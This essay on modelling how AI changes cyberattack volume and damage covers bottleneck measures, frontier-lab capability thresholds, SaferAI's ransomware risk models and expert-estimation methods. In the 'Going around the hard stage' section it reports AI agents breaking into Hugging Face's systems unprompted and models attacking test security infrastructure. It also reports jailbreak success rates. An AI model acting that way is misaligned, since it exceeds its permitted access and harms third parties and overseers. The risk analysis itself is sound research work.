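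Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with mass phishing emails. Attacks that require research on each victim are not scalable. To profit, a criminal must earn more from the average attempt than it costs. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of guessing a password from the name of the victim's dog. This may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. For the same reason, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that attackers can afford individual effort only on victims of unusually high value, which leaves most people out of danger.

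AI weakens this protection if it makes research on each victim cheap. Suppose a tailored message earns $500 once in a thousand tries, an average of 50 cents per message. At a cost of $5 per message, the attacker would lose money, so sends none. At 5 cents per message, the attack pays, and the attacker may send millions. Success per attempt is 0.1 per cent in both cases, so a model that includes only stage probabilities would not show the change.

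Herley points out that mass attacks are easy to notice, so they alert defenders and attract rival criminals to the same victims. A script that finds dozens of victims one day may not find dozens more the next. Murray and colleagues nevertheless see no shortage of small companies to attack, because there are tens of millions of them and 10 per cent of devices may still lack a security update four months after its release. The 2,000 attempts a year in their model would hardly reduce the number of targets, though a campaign that relies on one flaw could run out sooner.

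### Has AI raised the number of attacks?

Criminals seem to use AI mostly at the early stages. Of 832 accounts in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 67.3 per cent had used the company's models for preparation such as writing malware, and only 6.5 per cent for moving through a victim's network. These figures do not measure how many extra attacks this help made possible.

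The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed ransomware attacks from July to September 2026, a record for any quarter (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) gives another count of almost 3,000 for the same months. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point also found a record number of victims, and that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity. This pattern could reflect an influx of new attackers or the break-up of old gangs.

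Ransomware cases at Beazley Security, part of an insurance group, rose by about 38 per cent in the same quarter. EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that attackers got in through exposed online services in 28 per cent of the cases with a known entry route, up from 14 per cent the quarter before. If the 38 per cent is also a rise on the previous quarter, and the cases with no known entry route followed the same pattern, attacks through exposed services nearly tripled while all others grew by about 16 per cent. AI help with finding and exploiting flaws could produce such a jump, but so could a single serious flaw in widely used software.

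Estimates of AI's share of attacks do not show whether AI led to more successful attacks, because an attack linked to AI might have happened without it. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gives one of the highest estimates. Security researchers had already ridiculed a 2025 report that put the share of "AI-powered" attacks at 80 per cent, and Advania's *The rise of AI in cyber threats* notes that the report never defined the term.

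A rise in victim counts could come from more attackers, more attempts by each or a higher success rate. Separating these would also require counts of failed attempts. Murray and colleagues looked for such counts for ransomware groups and found none.

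## Which stage is the bottleneck, and does it stay the bottleneck?

The stage that limits an attacker most depends on what the attacker is short of. A group can fail most often at getting in and still spend most of its working days on reconnaissance, which almost never fails. AI help at either stage could then lead to more thefts.

### Four ways to measure a bottleneck

Suppose a group of ten people runs the earlier three-stage attack with reconnaissance added as the first stage, and each person can spend 190 days a year on attacks.

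| Stage | Stage probability | Days of work | Calendar days | Members able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Getting in | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Gaining privileges | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stealing data | 0.9 | 1 | 20 | 10 |

Which stage is the bottleneck depends on the measure. Getting in is the stage most likely to fail. Reconnaissance takes the most work, because the group spends eight days on every target, including the four in five it never gets into. Stealing the data takes the most calendar time, because the group copies files slowly to avoid notice. Gaining privileges requires the scarcest skill, which only one member has.

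If a failed stage takes as long as a successful one, the average attempt takes 8 + 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.5 days of work. The group therefore makes 200 attempts a year, and 18 of them succeed.

| Change | Attempts per year | Thefts per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 18 |
| Halve the work of reconnaissance | 345 | 31 |
| Double the chance of getting in | 190 | 34 |
| Train a second member to gain privileges | 200 | 18 |
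| Halve the calendar time for stealing data | 200 | 18 |

Halving the work of reconnaissance helps this group almost as much as doubling its chance of getting in, but a chain of stage probabilities would show only the second change. Some modellers do not re-estimate the effect of AI at stages that attackers already pass at least 85 per cent of the time. In this example they would skip reconnaissance, so they would have to raise their estimate of attempts per group to account for the 13 extra thefts.

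The second specialist adds nothing because the first is busy for only 80 of the 190 days. A rare skill limits the group only when the people who have it have more work than they can do.

Faster copying does not add thefts either, but it would matter to an attacker with a deadline. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of zero-day attacks, which use a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The attacker has to strike before the maker learns of the flaw and repairs it.

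### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez and colleagues measure bottlenecks by cost. They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require months of work or rare expertise. To track this, they propose something like an inflation index that follows the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks.

To fill the basket, they studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries, together with records of other incidents. They chose seven types of attack:

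- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service (overloading a service until it stops working)
- man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting traffic)
- SQL injection (reaching a database through a flaw in a website)
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in web pages).

Selection for the basket favored attack types that are common and harmful, and also types that AI seemed likely to help with. That last criterion suits an early-warning system, but it makes the basket a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers in general.

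They looked for bottlenecks in two ways. In one, they went through detailed reconstructions of real intrusions written by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and listed the main obstacles in each type of attack. For phishing, the obstacles were gathering information about the target, preparing the malicious payload and delivering it.

The other was a cost study, in which ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 well-known attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. For each stage of the kill chain, they estimated the days of work and the expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. Two experts estimated each of seven attacks, while one expert estimated each of the other six and a second commented. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money at $500,000 a year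 and called a stage a bottleneck if it needed at least 10 per cent of the attack's total resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

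The 10 per cent threshold is low for a chain of seven stages. If an attack's costs were spread evenly, each stage would account for 14 per cent and all seven would be bottlenecks. The attacks in the study had between two and three bottlenecks each. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the cost of a stage at the threshold would allow only 11 per cent more attacks for the same money, compared with 56 per cent more for weaponization at its average share of the cost.

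The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 greatly raises the averages in the third row. Without it, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6 to 11 per cent, and the average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The shares in the table add up to about 100 per cent, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks. If so, this stage took about 97 per cent of the resources in SolarWinds. With attacks this different, the average may not describe any single attack well.

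The study also leaves out two of the other measures. It counts a day of work requiring rare skill the same as a day of routine reading. And the experts estimated the resources used in attacks that had already happened, most of them notorious successes. Their estimates show where successful attackers spend their effort, which doesn't tell us where other attackers fail, since weaponization could take a third of the resources and still work nearly every time.

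In the last step, Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that require the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The model was allowed 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded in 40 per cent of tests of operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30 per cent of tests of malware development, 11 per cent of tests of information gathering and 6 per cent of tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and more numerous, and did not give them breakthrough abilities.

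### What newer models find hard

The order of difficulty seems to have reversed since Gemini was tested, when exploitation was its weakest skill and avoiding detection its strongest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports how a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 did on a set of short challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at exploiting vulnerabilities and at simulated network attacks, but only 52 per cent of the time at evading detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 85, 94 and 51 per cent on the same three skills. Gemini faced different challenges, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

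The skill that looks like the bottleneck in short tests, here evasion, may not be the bottleneck in a whole attack. If the three scores were stage probabilities, their product would have risen from 0.41 for Sol to 0.52 for Astra, an uplift of 1.28, and only evasion would have room left to improve. But Irregular also tested both models on long, multi-stage operations, where the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent, an uplift of 2.2. If evasion failures had been the main thing stopping Sol in those operations, success could hardly have doubled while evasion stayed the same. The limit may have been planning and recovery from mistakes, which the long operations also test.

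The target's difficulty also matters. On 226 challenges using real software and hardware, with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category.

### Thresholds that mention bottlenecks

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework says a model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real operations. The danger it describes is more attacks of existing kinds.

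OpenAI's definition does not include a way to measure a bottleneck. Labour and cost are better measures than probability because the concern is the volume of attacks. A model could reach the threshold without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

The second way assumes that finding and exploiting flaws is what holds attackers back. That may be true of many groups, but bank fraudsters who lack money mules would gain little from help with this. The wording also assumes that no other limit takes over once the model has removed the first. The word "removes" is demanding too, because a model that halved the work at every stage would double the number of attacks a group could make with the same labour, without removing any bottleneck.

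The word "existing" needs to refer to a particular date. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI considers only harms that nobody could cause without frontier AI, and gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline. If evaluators instead compared each new model with what attackers can already do using the previous one, a series of models could gradually remove a bottleneck without any single model appearing to do so.

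In a later post, OpenAI described the High level without mentioning bottlenecks, as covering models that can develop working zero-day exploits for attacking well-defended systems remotely, or that can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Testers can check for these capabilities more directly than they can check whether a bottleneck has gone, which also depends on the attackers. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it did so as a precaution for GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

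The definition of the next level, "Critical", does not mention bottlenecks. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting zero-day flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra meets this threshold. The evidence includes a series of exploits that took over a computer when its hardened browser opened a file. Irregular, however, found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, but whether a model meets the threshold depends heavily on what counts as hardened.

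OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes two risks that correspond to other factors in a risk model. Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors concerns the number of attackers, and increasing the impact they can achieve concerns the damage from each successful attack.

The thresholds may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still includes an assessment against the Critical level.

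### Going around the hard stage

An attacker who cannot pass a stage one way may try another, so a stage is no harder than the easiest route through it. One way to get into a network is to buy access from initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access to other criminals.

The invented group spends nine days per target on reconnaissance and trying to get in, and it succeeds with one target in five. Each network it enters takes 45 days of work, so it should buy access whenever a broker charges less than those days are worth. If bought access always works, the bottleneck becomes the group's specialist, who can spend two days on each of 95 networks a year. Of these, 45 per cent end in theft (0.5 × 0.9), so the group carries out about 43 thefts a year instead of 18.

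Once the ransomware group buys all its access, AI that helps with breaking in doesn't directly help it. The same AI could help the brokers, who would then have more access to sell and might charge less for it. An evaluator who looked only at how much the AI helped the group would miss this effect. Buying access is less useful to a spy agency that wants to get into one particular ministry, because there may be no broker selling access to it.

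AI can also improve a route that attackers rarely use. Suppose an attacker can try both a main route and a minor one, the two are independent, and AI raises the chance that the minor route works from 2 to 10 per cent.

| Chance that the main route works | Chance of getting in before | Chance of getting in after | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| 20% | 21.6% | 28% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 90.2% | 91% | 1.01 |

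The improvement makes a difference only in attacks where the main route fails, so it matters little if that route nearly always works and most if defenders have closed it.

AI models sometimes bypass a hard task instead of solving it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to, during a test of exploitation skills. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

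Analysts may also not know every route an attacker could take. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, had its security design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, found a way through in every completed run. An analyst who had identified the network's hardest stage using only the routes the designers knew about could have been wrong about what would stop these models.

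Substitution also complicates the cost index that Rodriguez and colleagues propose. A fixed basket of goods misstates the cost of living when shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Suppose two types of attack each cost $100 and serve the attacker equally well, and AI halves the cost of one. The average cost in the basket falls by 25 per cent, but an attacker who switches to the cheaper type saves 50 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way and plan to keep updating the basket.

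### When the bottleneck moves

Relieving one bottleneck usually makes another stage the bottleneck. Suppose the invented group buys no access, but AI cuts its reconnaissance from eight days per target to half a day. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Thefts per year | What limits the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 18 | Total labour, mostly for reconnaissance |
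| AI cuts reconnaissance to half a day | 475 | 43 | The specialist's time |
| A second member learns to gain privileges | 950 | 86 | Total labour, mostly for getting in |
| Defenders halve the chance of getting in | 1,086 | 49 | Total labour, mostly for getting in |

With faster reconnaissance, the group has enough labour for 950 attempts, but one specialist can keep up with only 475. Training a second specialist now doubles the number of thefts, although it would have made no difference at the start. An evaluator who tested AI help with gaining privileges before reconnaissance got faster would have found no effect on the number of thefts, but that finding would soon have stopped being true.

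Defenders, like attackers, can waste effort on a stage that is not the bottleneck. If defenders had halved the chance of getting in while the group still had only one specialist, the group would have used its spare labour to make 950 attempts instead of 475. The specialist would have been as busy as before, and there would still have been 43 thefts. Halving the chance of gaining privileges instead would have cut the thefts to about 21.

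These results depend on which stage limits the attacker at the time, so a model built around a single bottleneck, such as the computer worm model from the research organisation GovAI, needs revising when that stage gets easier. A chain of probabilities already includes the other stages, but it also needs revising because it leaves out the specialist's limited time.

Defenders are also using AI to make the attackers' hard stages harder. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage, if they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have widespread access to the same capabilities. Attackers would then have fewer flaws to exploit. But a fix protects a system only if someone installs it, and OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among several decades-old problems. If AI speeds up finding flaws much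 more than installing fixes, installation becomes the defenders' bottleneck.

Model developers can add a stage too, because an attacker who relies on a public model first has to get it to help. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. For an attacker who could ask only once, Astra would have to be almost five times as useful as Sol to make up for the extra refusals. Refusals hinder attackers less if they can keep rewording the request, and attackers with a capable model that has no safeguards avoid this stage.

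## How do published models chain expert estimates of AI uplift?

SaferAI's nine risk models, which it published in December 2025, chain expert estimates all the way from the number of attackers to the damage they cause. The steps are set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Every model uses the same equation:

annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × success per attempt × damage per successful attack.

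SaferAI calls these four terms, and the stage probabilities that make up the third, risk factors. Each factor has one estimate for attackers without useful AI and further estimates for attackers with increasingly capable AI. The uplift in annual damage is the change in the product of the four terms.

The purpose is to let regulators and companies set limits on harm. Murray and colleagues give the example of aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Thresholds such as OpenAI's are based on what a model can do and don't specify how much damage would follow.

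### The nine scenarios

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues started from lists that allow 560 combinations. They kept a few that were plausible and likely to involve substantial help from AI, most of which had been common in the past.

SaferAI describes attackers using a scale of operational capacity (OC) from RAND, an American research organisation. It runs from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An OC3 operation is comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million.

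| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small companies and regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| OC2 | Smaller organisations with valuable data | Data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized companies | Stealing access to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, shops and telecoms companies | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
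| OC4 | A regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | An electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| OC5 | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage |

The two ransomware scenarios differ mainly in target size, as do the two sabotage scenarios. SaferAI paired them to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger targets.

The scenarios leave out attacks that AI was unlikely to help with. This saved effort, but it also makes the share of scenarios in which AI increases the damage a poor estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

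### Choosing the stages

The model of ransomware against small companies uses 11 of the 14 ATT&CK tactics as stages. It leaves out Persistence, because a group that works quickly may not need it, and Credential Access, because it overlaps with Privilege Escalation. It counts Defense Evasion within the other stages.

The list also depends on what the attackers want. In this scenario the group both steals the data and encrypts it, so it has to pass the Impact stage, where the encryption happens. SaferAI notes that the gang Cl0p, once known for doing both, increasingly just steals data. SaferAI expects to have to revise or retire its models as criminals' habits change.

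Murray and colleagues give each stage a probability rather than a cost, because a probability always has a clear definition, while a cost estimate has to convert time, money and knowledge into a single unit. They account for costs elsewhere, for example in the number of attempts. If AI saves labour at an easy stage, the saving therefore affects the result only if the experts remember it when they estimate attempts per group.

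### The baseline for small-company ransomware

For each stage, SaferAI gives a most likely value and a range that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| Stage | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | None |
| Resource Development | 100% | None |
| Initial Access | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 25–90% |
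| Discovery | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | 80% | 60–90% |

The first two stages drop out of the multiplication, which leaves

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064.

Overall, 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed. The success probabilities of the four hardest stages (Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement) multiply to 0.137. The other five stages each succeed at least 80 per cent of the time, but their probabilities multiply to only 0.47, so more than half of the attacks that could get through the four hardest stages fail at one of the easier ones.

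Little direct evidence supports these values. For example, SaferAI found detailed statistics on software flaws but none on how often attempts to exploit them succeed. Where it could, it reasoned from figures on defences. It put Collection at 90 per cent partly because only 17 per cent of small businesses encrypt their data, and it rated Lateral Movement as harder partly because some companies keep isolated backups that an intruder cannot reach. It chose 50 per cent for Execution after weighing conflicting considerations.

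A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to one of the experts, who objected to all three. This suggests that review can catch errors a specialist would recognise, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine probabilities are accurate, since a reviewer with no better data may accept any reasonable-looking number.

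### From success per attempt to annual damage

The ransomware model uses a separate chain to estimate the number of actors. SaferAI assumes that about 700 criminal partners carry out attacks for the main ransomware gangs, and that about 200 of them are OC3 groups of around ten people. It then estimates that 40 per cent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through software flaws. This leaves 9.3 groups, which SaferAI rounds to 10. Lower and higher fractions give a range from 1 to 40.

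The damage has two parts. About 30 per cent of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000, so the average ransom per successful attack is $165,000. Recovery costs another $650,000, including lost business. The total is $815,000, or about $0.8 million. With 200 attempts per group, the baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year.

Recovery makes up four fifths of the damage. If AI made attackers better at negotiating and doubled the average ransom, the damage would rise by only 20 per cent, whereas doubling the success rate per attempt would double the damage.

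SaferAI checked the result against ransom income. In the model, 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year. At that rate, the roughly 3,000 people in the business would collect about $600 million, not far from the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. However, this check doesn't show whether the individual factors are right, because a model with twice as many attempts and half the success per attempt would give the same total.

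### Benchmarks as indicators

Nobody has measured how often a criminal group with a particular AI system passes each stage. SaferAI therefore uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. It considered more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two that the best models of 2025 had not yet mastered:

- **Cybench** has 40 puzzles from security competitions. SaferAI ranks them by how long the fastest human team took.
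- **BountyBench** has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check some of them.

The estimate for each risk factor is based on one of two benchmarks. In the small-company model, BountyBench informs the estimates for Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, the number of groups and the number of attempts. Cybench informs those for Lateral Movement, Impact, the chance that a victim pays, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations, and that the size of the ransom may have little to do with either.

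For each factor, SaferAI picks about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts estimate the factor's value if that task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. Murray and colleagues define "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten, and assume that the AI can also solve all the easier tasks. The estimates give points on a curve, which an analyst can use to find the uplift for an AI system with a given score.

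SaferAI reports results for two levels of AI capability. The first is the best AI of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench and OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model solved 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The second is a "saturated" level, at which AI solves even the hardest tasks. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, and GPT-6 Astra passed all of Irregular's short exploitation tests in September 2026. The saturated results are therefore probably the better guide to today's attackers, although they were forecasts about AI that the experts had never seen.

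To save work, SaferAI does not ask for new estimates of a probability that is already at least 85 per cent. In the small-company model, this rule fixes Discovery, Collection, Command and Control, and Exfiltration at their baseline values. Murray and colleagues argue that estimating uplift for such factors adds little, which is true of each stage alone. But the four stages have a joint headroom of 1.71, so perfect AI help at all of them would produce 71 per cent more successful attacks, and this part of the model would show none of that increase.

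SaferAI also assumes that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not improve. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimated uplift. If AI doubles the damage its users do, but only half of the attackers can get its help, total damage rises by 50 per cent instead of 100. SaferAI left out a factor for access because people can still get around the safeguards on leading models, but it expects the factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

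### The IDEA protocol

The experts follow the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer a question, learn what the others think and answer again. It has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes estimates alone.
2. The experts meet to compare their estimates and reasons.
3. Each expert makes a second, private set of estimates.
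4. The organisers combine the second set.

For every quantity, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within the range. For the chance of passing a stage, an expert might give a range of 40 to 80 per cent, a best guess of 60 per cent, and 90 per cent confidence in the range. Experts asked for a range tend to make it too narrow, and the protocol is meant to reduce this overconfidence by letting them choose the range first and then judge how sure they are of it.

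SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Experienced forecasters ran the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round (ten factors with five benchmark tasks each), or 200 numbers. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so SaferAI did it only for ransomware against small companies.

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the human experts, answering as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as someone who leads simulated attacks on large companies. It worked through the evidence in several steps and made only one round of estimates because a second had made little difference in early tests. A human expert then checked for implausible values. Most comparisons between scenarios therefore rest on the judgement of a single language model. SaferAI also ran the small-company scenario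 this way, and the human experts expected a much larger increase in damage than the model's estimates showed.

### From estimates to a range of damage

SaferAI turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For stage probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars it uses a related distribution called PERT, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Its mean is

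(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If the number of groups is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 49, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 49) / 6 = 15. The long upper tail makes the mean 50% higher than the most likely value. The $102 million baseline multiplies most likely values, so it is only a rough calculation and may not be the mean of the annual damage, or even its most likely value.

The full calculation uses Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing values at random many times and looking at the spread of results. Each round has three steps:

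1. Pick one expert at random.
2. Draw a value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions.
3. Multiply the values to get the annual damage.

Taking all the estimates in a round from one expert preserves that expert's general optimism or pessimism. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles two factors and another thinks it changes neither. If each round uses a single expert, the uplift is 4 half the time and 1 the other half, for a mean of 2.5. If each factor were drawn independently from either expert, the uplift would be 4 a quarter of the time, 2 half the time and 1 a quarter of the time, for a mean of 2.25.

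SaferAI drew 100,000 samples from the simulated experts for the small-company scenario:

| Result | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, late-2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Success per attempt, saturated level | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Annual damage, late-2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Annual damage, saturated level | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

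These most likely values are not directly comparable with the hand-calculated baseline. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each factor, while the table gives the most likely value of the product, which is usually lower when the factors are very uncertain. A direct comparison would therefore make success per attempt appear to fall from 6.4 to 1.6 per cent and annual damage appear unchanged. Multiplying the late-2025 stage probabilities in the same way as the baseline raises success per attempt to about 10 per cent.

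With late-2025 AI, the high estimate of annual damage is about 200 times the low one. According to SaferAI, no single one of the four main factors accounts for most of this uncertainty, so better data on one factor, such as attempts, would still leave the range wide. The range covers uncertainty about average annual damage, not how damage varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare but enormous losses separately.

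They also think numerical forecasts are easier to refute than statements that AI "significantly" increases risk. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and none of the increase appears, something in the model must be wrong. A range this wide loses much of that advantage, because the true damage could double or halve several times and still fall within it.

### Results across the scenarios

With late-2025 AI, expected annual damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs. The language model's explanation was that AI can already write personalised emails and collect information about their recipients.

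Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The language model's stated rationale was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the falls are partly an artefact, because the model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages.

Uplift also did not rise or fall steadily with skill from OC1 to OC5. The models generally produced higher damage estimates at the saturated level than at the late-2025 level. In the scenario about sabotaging a large electricity company, for instance, the language model's assessment was that late-2025 AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could.

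None of the four main risk factors dominated across the scenarios, and success per attempt did not reliably predict whether damage would rise or fall. In the data-theft scenario, late-2025 AI did not improve success per attempt, but the number of attacks and the expected damage both rose more than in most other scenarios. In the large-company ransomware scenario, success per attempt improved but the damage fell, mainly because ransom estimates were lower.

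AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but made little difference to the number attacking large ones. For electricity companies, however, the number of attackers grew more for the large company, while the number of successful attacks grew more for the small one.

SaferAI names five tactics as having the most influence on the uplift in success per attempt: Execution, Impact, Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. In the small-company model, these are the only five stages with a baseline below 85 per cent, and so the only ones for which anyone estimated the effect of AI. In that scenario at least, the result is not evidence that AI helps less at the other stages.

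### Dividing the credit

SaferAI divides the uplift among the factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. An analyst switches the factors from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each switch adds. A factor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all the orders.

In the invented five-stage chain, the easy stages added 3.8 percentage points if counted first and 7.7 if counted last. The Shapley value resolves this dependence on order by averaging the two figures, which gives 5.8 points, or 42 per cent of the total gain.

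SaferAI applies the method to the logarithm of the damage, which makes it much simpler. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If AI changes a factor from B to U, the switch therefore adds

log U − log B = log(U/B),

whichever other factors have already changed. Every order gives the same answer, so there is nothing left to average, and each factor's Shapley value is just the logarithm of its own proportional gain. In the invented chain, the easy stages have a gain of 1.62 and stage D a gain of 2, so the easy stages receive 41 per cent of the credit.

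SaferAI also looks at which stages are bottlenecks, using a different measure, normalised surprisal. A stage's surprisal is −log p, where p is its probability, and dividing this by the total for all stages gives the stage's share of the difficulty. Since −log p equals log(1/p), surprisal is the logarithm of headroom.

We can compare the two measures for the small-company model using the most likely values from the baseline and from the simulated experts. SaferAI's attribution uses means, so its shares will differ somewhat.

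| Stage | Baseline | With late-2025 AI | Share of AI credit | Share of baseline difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 20% | 19% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 41% | 25% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 17% | 13% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 16% | 16% |
| Impact | 80% | 82% | 6% | 8% |
| The four stages fixed at baseline | 85–90% | Not estimated | 0% | 19% |

The five gains multiply to an uplift of 1.63. The four fixed stages make up almost a fifth of the difficulty, slightly more than Lateral Movement, but they cannot add to the uplift.

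Each stage is credited according to how much AI changes its probability of success, so all the credit can go to a stage that hardly limits the attacker. Suppose that AI raises the probability for stage C of the invented chain from 0.8 to 0.9 and leaves stage D at 0.1. Stage C then receives all the credit, although stage D accounts for 83 per cent of the difficulty. A defender who used the credit to identify attackers' main obstacles would miss stage D, which stops nine out of ten attacks that reach it.

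SaferAI expresses each factor's credit as a percentage of all the changes in a scenario, including falls. If one factor doubles and another drops by a fifth, damage rises by 60 per cent, and the factors receive 76 and −24 per cent of the credit. The percentages do not show the size of the uplift, so a factor can have 76 per cent of the credit in a scenario where AI hardly changes the damage.

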